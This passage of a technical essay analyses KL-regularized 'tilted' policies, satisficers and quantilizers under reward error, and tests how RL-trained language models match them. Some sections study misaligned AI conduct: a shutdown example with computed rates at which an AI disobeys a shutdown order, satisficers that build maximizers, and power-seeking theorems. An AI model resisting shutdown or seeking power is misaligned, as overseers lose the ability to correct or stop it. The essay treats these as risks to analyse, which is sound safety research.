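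Independence is the weakest assumption, and even unbiased errors aren't enough without it. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which V follows a standard normal distribution, the reward is exact when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it includes normal noise with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of V. But almost every extremely high reward comes from a noisy score within the range, so demanding higher and higher rewards never pushes the average V past 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because a better answer needs less luck to reach a given score.)

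More generally, an exact formula governs the average true value as β rises:

dE[V]/dβ = Cov(V, r)

The covariance is calculated under the current tilted policy, so true value rises with β only while better options tend to have higher rewards among those the policy actually chooses. When D is worthless, the mean true value is 0.60 at β = 0, 0.74 at β = 0.5, 0.59 at β = 1 and 0.12 at β = 2, even though the mean reward rises throughout.

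Gao, Schulman and Hilton found such a decline in 2023 when they optimized small reward models. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and value, though they say those reward models may also have had heavier tails than the ones they tested themselves.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed on 30,000 random strings of tokens, as did Starling's on 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat had written. Starling's rewards on random strings were harder to classify, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution. The researchers also searched for strings whose Starling rewards were too high. Producing the best one 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, but it would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence because the string is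 so improbable.

This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. Both models are small, the researchers measured rewards rather than errors, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings to search. A model with a finite context has only finitely many inputs, so strictly speaking its rewards can't have a heavy tail. Z is then finite, but a few extreme scores can dominate it and produce much the same behaviour as a heavy tail would.

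### A satisficer whose standard is too high

A plateau doesn't prevent catastrophic Goodhart either. Kwa and colleagues prove a version of their result for an agent that chooses at random among all options with a reward of at least t, and they note that this agent could be a satisficer. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of V, the average true value returns to the reference's average as t rises. This version requires slightly stronger assumptions about the tails.

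For example, suppose one answer in ten has a true value of 10 and the rest have 0. The reward is the true value plus an independent error, which exceeds x with probability 1/x³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−x) in the light-tailed case.

| Aspiration level | Share of answers accepted, heavy-tailed error | Mean true value, heavy-tailed error | Mean true value, light-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
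| None | All | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 1 in 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 1 in 4,700 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 1 in 114,000 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1.0 | 10.0 |

A level of 11 selects almost perfectly because few worthless answers reach it. At a level of 1,000, an answer needs a huge error to pass, and a true value of 10 hardly helps. A quantilizer that accepts the same share of answers would give the same results. Its guarantee still holds, but when q is one in a billion, it allows a billionfold increase in harm.

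The satisficer is therefore safe only with a moderate standard, but the tilted policy has no safe setting when rewards have heavy tails. This is the clearest case where the label is useful for prediction.

### Replacing argmax with softmax

Some people have argued that softmax itself removes much of the danger of maximizing. The argument came up in the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a LessWrong post by Alex Turner and Garrett Baker. The post criticizes agents that search all possible plans and take the one with the highest score, an operation called argmax, on the grounds that such a search will find plans that fool the scoring procedure.

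Wei Dai replied that an AI that doesn't maximize would lose a fair competition with one that does. Turner answered that argmax wastes effort, because the agent has to defend its scoring against every deceptive plan its search turns up, and that the agent would do better to leave large parts of the space of plans unexplored.

Another commenter went further and argued that nobody will build useful advanced AI from argmax, because predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that picking the top estimate mostly selects for noise. On this view, handling the uncertainty properly leads to something more like softmax, so many standard arguments about AI risk rest on a misunderstanding.

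Wei Dai asked which arguments would fail. Suppose a superintelligent AI with a flawed utility function receives an order to shut down. If it expects far more utility from continuing, softmax also puts a probability near 1 on continuing. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the AI disobeys 73 percent of the time if continuing is worth 1 unit more, 99.3 percent if it is worth 5 more and 99.995 percent if it is worth 10 more. With β = 0.1, the gap has to be ten times larger to produce the same probabilities.

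The other commenter's best point is that softmax with a small β protects against noise in the agent's estimates. Suppose a million plans are equally good, and the agent's estimates of them have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Argmax picks a plan that the agent overrates by about 4.9 on average. Softmax with a small β picks a plan that the agent overrates by only about β on average, or 0.5 when β = 0.5.

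The commenter also answered Wei Dai's example by saying that uncertainty about the distant future makes an agent's plans converge on empowerment (keeping its options open), whatever its utility function. Small flaws in that function would then matter less and less. But shutting down leaves an agent with hardly any options, so an agent that values its own options has a reason to resist a shutdown order. Wei Dai disagreed, replying that the original case against argmax seems to still hold if softmax replaces argmax.

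Wei Dai is right about large gaps in expected utility, but a reference policy that favors one action can increase the gap needed to make the other likely. If the reference policy obeys the shutdown order all but once in a million times, then at β = 1 the expected utility of continuing must exceed that of obeying by about 13.8 before the regularized policy is equally likely to do either.

### A capped reward still rewards certainty

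A designer could try to build a plateau by capping the reward. *Mild optimization*, a reference article about AI systems that don't push their goals to extremes, explains why this may not be enough. In its example, an AI receives a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the AI can't be certain that it has succeeded, so a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has a higher expected utility than one with a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always raises the probability a little, a maximizer will use all the energy it can get.

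The plateau in this case applies to outcomes, but the AI chooses among plans. A plan's expected utility equals its chance of success, so it doesn't level off until success is certain.

A tilted policy with the same capped reward may be much less extreme. The two plans differ by 0.0009 in expected utility, so at β = 1 the better plan's relative weight grows by a factor of only 1.0009. A reward between 0 and 1 also keeps Z at or above 1, so no weight ratio can exceed exp(β), which is 2.72 at β = 1. This bound gives the policy a guarantee like a quantilizer's, even though its weight ratios still rise with every gain in expected utility. At β = 1000, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, the better plan's relative weight grows by a factor of 2.5, and exp(β) is too large to be a useful bound. A useful guarantee therefore requires both the cap and a small β.

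Capping the reward causes problems if the true stakes are unbounded. For example, Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. Capping works better when the reward is only a rough proxy, as in Atari games, where researchers commonly clip score changes to between −1 and 1.

### Satisficers that build maximizers

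One way to keep an AI from pursuing certainty is to apply the standard to its plan instead of the outcome. The AI might accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of painting a car pink. This allows mild plans, but *Mild optimization* points out that it also allows extreme ones, since a plan with a 99.999999 percent chance passes too. One acceptable plan may be to build a powerful maximizer to paint the car. Stuart Armstrong stated a stronger version of this worry in the title of a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*.

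The article claims only that a satisficer, which has no reason to stop being one, may also have no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer. How likely it is to become one depends on how it finds acceptable plans. Suppose the reference policy proposes building a maximizer once in 10,000 proposals, and half of all its proposals are acceptable. A threshold satisficer then builds one about once in 5,000 decisions. If the four answers stand for the other plans, and the maximizer's expected reward is 10, the tilted policy at β = 1 builds one 30 percent of the time.

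The satisficer's low rate of building a maximizer still isn't safe if the change is permanent. An agent that makes 5,000 such decisions has a 63 percent chance of building a maximizer at least once. A satisficer that searches with a powerful optimizer, or looks for the easiest acceptable plan, could build one much sooner.

*Mild optimization* considers quantilizers more promising, because a quantilizer is less willing to rewrite itself into a maximizer than to take any other acceptable action. Gillen is more cautious. He thinks quantilizers may still build or become maximizers, and suggests penalizing plans that gain much more power than expected. The bound is consistent with both views, because it limits a quantilizer to being at most 1/q times as likely as the reference to build a maximizer, but doesn't rule this out and gives no protection if building one is common under the reference.

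### Rules that can serve many goals

Some arguments about AI risk don't depend on the difference between satisficing and maximizing. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study rules whose choices change when someone swaps the utilities of different outcomes. Their example is a version of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings.

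| Rule | Assignments that favour survival | Assignments that favour death | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure maximizer | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer, aspiration level 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

All three rules favour survival more often than death, because two of the three endings require survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then for every set of utilities, at least n times as many ways of reassigning those utilities to outcomes favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem covers softmax, satisficing, best-of-n and quantilizing with a uniform reference, and even a rule that minimizes utility. Staying active and gaining resources usually keep more outcomes reachable, so agents following these rules tend to seek power under most assignments of utility.

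The result is mainly about counting endings, and even an agent that picks one at random survives two times in three. It also doesn't show which rewards developers will choose, and developers don't pick them at random. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build a misaligned AI that seeks power. They add that the results don't apply to agents whose choices can't be redirected in this way, and are less worrying if only the agent's immediate actions, not the final outcomes, can be redirected.

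An uneven reference is another exception. The proof requires that when two outcomes swap utilities, their probabilities under the rule swap too, but a KL-regularized policy's probabilities also depend on the reference. Suppose shutting down has a reference probability of 0.99, and two ways of continuing have 0.005 each. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and both the tilted policy at β = 1 and the satisficer with a level of 3 favour shutting down in four of them.

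### Which dangers a plateau removes

The shutdown example also shows which dangers depend on a plateau. In the table, the second way of continuing always has a reward of 0.

| Reward for shutting down | Reward for the first way of continuing | Tilted policy (β = 1) shuts down | Satisficer (level 3) shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 57% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.006% | 99.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 0.9% | 0% |

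The first two rows differ only in that continuing scores higher in the second. The tilted policy then stops obeying, while the satisficer behaves the same because shutting down is still good enough. A plateau removes this danger, whether the higher score is real or an error. A low enough ceiling on weight ratios also removes it, even without a plateau.

In the last row, shutting down no longer meets the satisficer's standard, so the satisficer never obeys. The tilted policy still obeys about one time in a hundred. The plateau can't help when the safe option falls below it. It also can't remove harm that is already common under the reference policy, or stop an agent from choosing an acceptable plan that builds a maximizer.

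## Whether trained language models behave like tilted policies

The tilted policy is the exact optimum of J, whereas a trained language model comes from a limited number of approximate updates. To compare the two, researchers need the rewards and the model's answer probabilities before and after training. That is hard for free text because there are too many possible answers to list.

### A test with few enough options to count

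Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, avoided the problem by giving Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, tasks with only a few possible answers. In one task the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next, and in the other it chose the next of twelve checkpoints in a heat-conduction problem. Each choice had a fixed reward that wasn't in the prompt. Song and Zhu trained the model for eight rounds and sampled it 4,096 times from each starting point in every round. They compared the changes in its choices with those the tilted-policy formula predicts from the model before this training.

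The predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.76 in the safety task and 0.89 in the physics task. These correlations support the exponential form, but they show only that the predicted and observed changes tended to rise and fall together, not that each predicted probability was right. Song and Zhu also fitted one scale factor per task to the same runs.

That scale factor shows how far training fell short of the optimum. Song and Zhu's KL coefficient of 0.375 corresponds to β = 2.7 in the first round. After each round they made the current model the new reference, so the tilts multiplied, and eight perfectly optimized rounds would have produced β = 21.3. The β fitted to the model's choices was about 7.0 in the safety task and 6.2 in the physics task. Song and Zhu attribute the gap to the limited number of updates and samples. With a coefficient of 1.5 or more, which makes the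 optimal change per round smaller, training came close to the implied β.

A model with limited training can therefore still roughly follow the formula, but with a lower β. The tilt was also specific to the trained task, since training on the safety task barely changed the model's choices in the physics task.

### Clipped updates and estimated penalties

Most training also differs from the formula in other ways. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and its popular variant Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) limit how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20 percent, the training objective gives no extra reward for making a token more than 1.2 times as likely as it was when the model generated the data. This slows training but doesn't limit the total change, because twenty such updates can make the token 38 times as likely.

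Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that this clipping biases the updates. Zhang focuses on agents whose tasks take minutes, where an older copy of the model often produces the training data. Even when that copy has the same parameters as the one being trained, the generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token.

Training algorithms also have to estimate the KL penalty from sampled answers. For each sample, GRPO usually adds

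w − 1 − log w, where w = π0(x)/π(x)

This averages to KL(π ‖ π0) over answers drawn from π, as it should. But the algorithm updates the model with the gradient of these sampled terms. If it treats the samples as fixed, the average gradient is the gradient of KL(π0 ‖ π), which swaps the two policies. Liu, Liu and colleagues criticize GRPO's penalty on the general ground that a formula suited to estimating a quantity's value may be unsuitable as a training loss.

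The swapped penalty has a different optimum. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives it, and in the notation used here it is

π(x) = π0(x) / (β·[λ − r(x)])

where λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For the four answers at β = 1, λ is about 4.07, and the policy gives A, B, C and D 12, 10, 7 and 71 percent. The tilted policy gives them 10, 16, 22 and 53 percent. The formula resembles softsatisficing, in which probability is also inversely proportional to a shortfall. But λ moves with the best available reward, so it isn't a standard set in advance, and the policy still has no plateau.

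Two algorithms can also score about equally on the training objective and still produce different models. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) considered PPO's treatment of the KL penalty ad hoc and built an alternative from the tilted-policy formula. They trained one-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and to answer in dialogues. Their method optimized the objective about as well as PPO, but a language model judge consistently preferred their method's outputs to PPO's.

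### Which recipes keep the penalty

Recent recipes differ in whether they use a KL penalty and in which policy it keeps the model close to.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as optimizing reward minus a KL penalty toward the base model. It also cites two 2025 papers that recommend dropping the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *iGRPO* (2026) drops it after finding that several small coefficients brought only marginal gains. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) still presents a penalty toward the initial model as part of the standard objective.

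Other training methods replace the fixed reference with a more recent policy. Zhang's method keeps the model close to whichever copy generated the data, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does the same in its GRPO baseline for models trained from scratch.

| Recipe | Policy that the penalty pulls toward | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, simulations | The initial policy | 0.01 and 0.05 |
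| *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO baseline | The policy that generated the data | 0.04 |
| Song and Zhu | The model from the previous round | 0.375 |
| *iGRPO* | None | 0 |

These are published research recipes, so they don't show what companies use for their largest models.

A moving reference matters because the tilts add up. If each step tilts the previous policy, β keeps growing with the number of steps, and the policy approaches a maximizer for as long as training continues. The developer therefore sets the effective β by choosing when to stop. With a fixed reference, further training only brings the model closer to the same optimum.

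The evidence on removing the KL penalty is mixed. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, and its error rate rose during training. *iGRPO* lost little by removing it. The two results are compatible because the settings differ. *Target Policy Optimization* trained small models from scratch with several updates on the same data, and the penalty kept them from drifting too far from that data. *iGRPO* trained language models that could already reason.

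*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with a checker that sometimes makes mistakes. Without a KL penalty, the share of bad answers moves toward 0 or 1, depending on how reliable the checker is. With any positive KL coefficient, it settles in between. The tilted policy also keeps some bad answers at every finite β.

A strong penalty can preserve diversity, but the tradeoff depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model with penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 and compared the results with a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training. The table shows results for the highest coefficient, 0.3, which corresponds to β = 3.3. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct.

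| Task | Diversity score, KL penalty | Diversity score, replay | Pass@8, KL penalty | Pass@8, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0.931 | 0.557 | 0.825 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | 0.099 | 0.039 | 0.207 | 0.816 |

The formula suggests why a penalty of this strength could hurt performance on a hard task. If the reference policy solves a problem one time in a thousand, the tilted policy at β = 3.3 solves it only 2.7 percent of the time, which gives a pass@8 of about 20 percent.

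### Pass/fail rewards give the tilted policy a plateau

With the flat rewards common in training on mathematics and code, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the tilted policy keeps all correct answers in their reference proportions. If p is the reference probability of a correct answer, its probability under the tilted policy is

p·exp(β) / (1 − p + p·exp(β))

For p = 0.2 this gives the following values:

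| β | Correct answers | Weight ratio, correct | Weight ratio, incorrect | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.02 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 83% | 4.17 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 5.00 | 0.0002 | 1.61 |
| Infinite | 100% | 5 | 0 | 1.61 |

In the limit, the policy is the reference policy conditioned on the output being correct, which is the policy of a threshold satisficer with an aspiration level of 1.

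This reverses the usual meaning of a large β. With graded rewards, a KL coefficient of 0.001 makes the tilted policy strongly favor outputs with even slightly higher rewards. With pass/fail rewards, the same coefficient makes the policy almost identical to a satisficer, and no correct answer becomes more than 1/p times as likely as it was before tilting.

Dymetman suggests choosing the desired pass rate instead of β, because the β needed to reach a given pass rate varies widely with how often the reference already passes. To reach 90 percent, β has to be 4.4 if the reference passes 10 percent of the time and 2.2 if it passes half the time. If the reference already passes 90 percent of the time, β can be zero.

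GX-Chen and colleagues list equal rewards as one of the common settings in which the optimum itself is narrow. If two correct solutions earn the same reward and the reference gives one a hundred times as often as the other, the tilted policy does too, whatever the value of β. That is a fair complaint if one wants varied solutions, but the narrowness comes from the reference, and a threshold satisficer would have it as well.

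### Why correct answers disappear in practice

If trained models matched the tilted policy, pass/fail training would leave the variety among correct answers unchanged. It would also never lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, on a problem used in training. A positive β raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem that the reference sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and therefore pass@k for every k.

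Researchers often find the opposite on test problems. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls it a central paradox that pass@k frequently falls while single-attempt accuracy rises. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised a small model's single-attempt score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 46.9 to 52.7 percent but lowered its pass@8 from 77.6 to 75.5 percent. Averaged over six benchmarks, however, pass@8 rose from 44.2 to 45.4 percent. A fall on test problems is only indirect evidence against the formula, because the model never received a reward on those problems.

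Pass@k can also miss a loss of variety. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) found that GRPO narrowed the range of solutions on GSM8K, but its confidence intervals for pass@8 and pass@32 overlapped heavily with those of the other training methods.

One cause is the way ordinary gradient ascent approaches the optimum. Suppose the model stores a separate score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. If x and y are both correct, the gradient of the expected reward changes the log-odds between them at the rate

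(π(x) − π(y))·(1 − pass rate)

The odds of the more likely answer over the less likely one therefore grow, even though both earn the same reward. The effect fades only as the pass rate nears 1. A KL penalty restores the reference odds if training continues long enough, but a weak penalty does so slowly.

Random sampling can create an imbalance even between answers that start equally likely. Li and colleagues simulated a policy over 300 possible responses, including two groups of 20 correct responses, with each group starting at about 48 percent of the probability. At every step the policy drew 8, 16 or 32 responses and was updated with a GRPO-style rule. The two groups' probabilities diverged, generally more when each step used fewer samples.

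In a larger set of 900 runs, some with a smaller second group, Li and colleagues tracked when a group's probability fell so low that a training step would produce less than one example of it on average. This happened in 832 runs, or 92.4 percent. Only 2.6 percent of those groups rose back above that level within the next 200 steps, because a response that the model never produces can't earn a reward. These runs used KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05, so a penalty in the range that researchers use did not prevent these drops.

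Their remedy is to store varied correct answers from the initial model and train on them again when the current model has become less likely to give them. Across the six benchmarks, the small model's average pass@8 was 46.9 percent with this method and 45.4 percent with GRPO, while single-attempt accuracy was almost the same.

Some models can't represent the tilted policy. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that pass if the first and last tokens match. The trained model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't check for a match. The easiest way to pass reliably is to repeat one token three times.

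| β | What the trained model produces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 000 in 37% of cases, with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20% and 222 in 14% |
| 10 | 000 in 97% |
| 100 | 000 in 99.6% |

The reference conditioned on passing would give almost half its probability to the six passing sequences that the trained model no longer produces. Dymetman calculates that other models of the same restricted kind come much closer to this conditioned distribution, but their pass rates are lower. As β rises, any advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs the loss of variety. A large β therefore produces something close to a satisficer when the model can represent any policy, but it can produce a narrow maximizer when the model is restricted.

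The opposite failure happens when correct answers are too rare. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Foster and colleagues on how much sampling an algorithm needs to get close to the optimum of J. In the worst case, the amount needed grows at least in proportion to the smaller of the largest weight ratio and exp(β·R), where R is the highest possible reward.

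For example, if the reference solves a problem one time in a million, the tilted policy at β = 25 solves it 99.999 percent of the time. An algorithm may need about a million samples to find that policy, and a GRPO run that draws eight answers per attempt will almost never draw a correct one. The trained model then stays close to the reference on that problem, even when β is large.

Limiting KL divergence isn't enough to preserve variety either. *ReCo* (2026) compared GRPO with a modified version on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. By the end of training, the two had similar KL values, but the modified version's entropy was four times as high (0.164 versus 0.041). So we can't tell from a model's KL divergence from the reference whether it has discarded wrong answers or merely settled on a few correct ones.

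### Settling for any answer that passes, but maximizing the chance of passing

Even when many finished answers earn the same reward, the choices that lead to them may differ in expected reward. An agent that earns nothing extra beyond one pink car still has a reason to keep raising its chance of getting that car. A language model writing a solution is in a similar position because it has to pick a method before it knows whether the result will pass.

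Suppose a model can start a solution in two ways that are equally likely under the reference. The first leads to a correct answer 40 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. Brown and colleagues give the rule by which a tilted policy picks each token. It multiplies the token's reference probability by a factor that reflects how the whole answer could turn out. With pass/fail rewards this factor is proportional to

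1 − p + p·exp(β)

where p is the chance that the reference will complete the answer correctly from that point. At β = 25 the odds between the two openings are 4 to 1, and raising β further doesn't change them noticeably. The tilted policy favours the better opening only as much as is needed to keep every correct answer in its reference proportion.

A training method may instead tilt each token by its expected reward, using the factor exp(β·p). The odds are then exp(25·0.3), or about 1,800 to 1. As β rises, this rule ends up always choosing the opening with the best chance of passing, so it maximizes the pass rate even though all correct answers are worth the same. Zhang shows that tilting tokens by their expected advantage gives the same policy as tilting whole answers only in a special case. To recover the whole-answer policy, the method must use values that also account for the tilting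 of later tokens.

The same thing happens when a model can choose its strategy but can't control how well it carries it out. Suppose two strategies are equally likely under the reference and pass 90 and 80 percent of the time. At β = 100, the tilted policy over strategies favours the better one by exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1. *All Work And No Play* proves that the swapped KL penalty doesn't prevent such concentration, though it slows it down. In this example, it would leave the weaker strategy with 4.8 percent of the probability. A policy over whole answers that could drop only the failed attempts would favour the better strategy by just 9 to 8.

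A model trained on pass/fail rewards can be indifferent between two correct answers and still strongly prefer the method more likely to produce a correct answer. Whether it satisfices depends on whether we evaluate its answers or the choices that lead to them.

### When rewards are graded

A reward model that scores answers on a continuous scale removes the plateau even over finished answers. If two correct answers score 0.90 and 0.95, the odds of the better one against the other are 1.16 times their reference value at β = 3, 3.5 times at β = 25, and about 5·10²¹ times at β = 1000. Adding a small bonus or penalty to a pass/fail reward also removes the plateau. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* includes GRPO runs with a length penalty, which makes some correct answers worth more than others.

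GRPO can also enlarge small differences. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers in a group score 0.90 and half score 0.92, their adjusted rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed and half had passed. A designer who thinks both scores are good enough would have to give them the same reward before this step, because the adjustment removes the size of the original gap.

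With pass/fail rewards, all correct answers in a group still receive the same value after the adjustment, so the plateau remains. But the adjustment changes how strongly training favours correct answers over incorrect ones. The gap between their values is 2.5 when 20% of answers pass, 2 when 50% pass and about 10 when 99% pass. A single KL coefficient therefore implies a different effective β for different problems, and for the same problem as the model improves.

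### Sampling temperature is a different operation

People who use a language model can often set its temperature, which controls how random its output is. Temperature rescales the model's own log-probabilities one token at a time, without using any reward, so changing it is different from changing β, even though both involve a softmax.

Even the same temperature applied to whole answers would give a different result. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 60 percent of the time and "No" 40 percent. After "Yes" it gives one of ten equally likely explanations, and after "No" it always gives the same one. The most likely complete answer is "No" with its explanation, at 40 percent, while each "Yes" answer has a probability of 6 percent.

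A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. Applying it token by token gives "Yes" a probability of 0.36/0.52, or 69 percent, so the probability of the most likely whole answer falls from 40 to 31 percent. Applying the temperature to whole answers would instead raise it to 82 percent.

Applying a temperature T to whole-answer probabilities is itself a tilt, with log π(x) as the reward and 1/T − 1 as the inverse temperature. When T is below 1, it favours answers that were already likely, whether or not they are good. Tilting by a pass/fail reward leaves the relative odds of correct answers unchanged, but a temperature of 0.5 changes odds of 3 to 1 between two correct answers into 9 to 1.

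Song and Zhu found that lowering the temperature of their trained models from 1 to 0.7 concentrated the models' choices and raised the mean reward, as further training would. Unlike further training, it did not make the choices between pairs of states fit better with a single overall ranking.

### Whether models stop at a target

Another way to look for satisficing is to give a trained model a task in which it should stop at a target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four such tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. After every step, the model received the simulation's state, its rewards and the full history as text.

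In one task the model had to keep a quantity within 10 units of a target. The quantity changed at random by between −5 and +3 each step, so adding one unit per step was enough on average. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but lost 110 points in any step where the quantity was 11 units above the target. A second task had two such quantities, and in a third the model had to balance two goals with diminishing returns.

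The fourth task was to harvest a resource that regrows. The best policy follows from the rules. A model that leaves about 14 of the maximum 20 units can take nearly 6 units every step, while one that takes everything gets only 1 unit per step from then on.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that the models succeeded in some runs and behaved sensibly for tens of steps in many others. When they failed, they often did so in consistent ways, by continuing to add to a quantity that was already too high, neglecting one of two goals, or repeating their own earlier actions. The models could wait when managing one quantity but had trouble doing so with two. In the harvesting task, GPT-4o mini tended to let the resource reach its maximum and then take too little. *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same benchmarks, adds that models usually don't recover once they switch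 to pursuing a single goal without limit.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimization, but they designed the tasks so that a model loses reward if it ignores the targets. A competent maximizer would therefore stay within the range, as a satisficer would. Neither would endlessly increase a quantity or take too little of a resource. Repetition of earlier actions explains both failures more simply, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest it may also cause the runaway cases.

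The tests are even weaker evidence about the tilted form. In that formula, r(x) is the reward used in training, while the rewards in BioBlue were only text in a prompt. A model could follow the tilted policy for its training reward exactly and still manage a simulated resource badly. Both models also date from 2024, so current models may not make the same mistakes.

Developers can make a model respect a threshold by building one into how it selects answers. SITAlign, the method from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, does this for secondary rewards such as harmlessness. It applies the threshold while the model generates an answer and leaves the model's training unchanged, so its success shows that a threshold can be useful but doesn't show that the underlying model has one.

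A direct test for a plateau would compare a model's answer probabilities before and after training on rewards that differ only among acceptable answers. A tilted policy would favour the higher-scoring ones, while a threshold satisficer would leave their relative odds unchanged. Song and Zhu's method of counting choices in small tasks would make this experiment possible.
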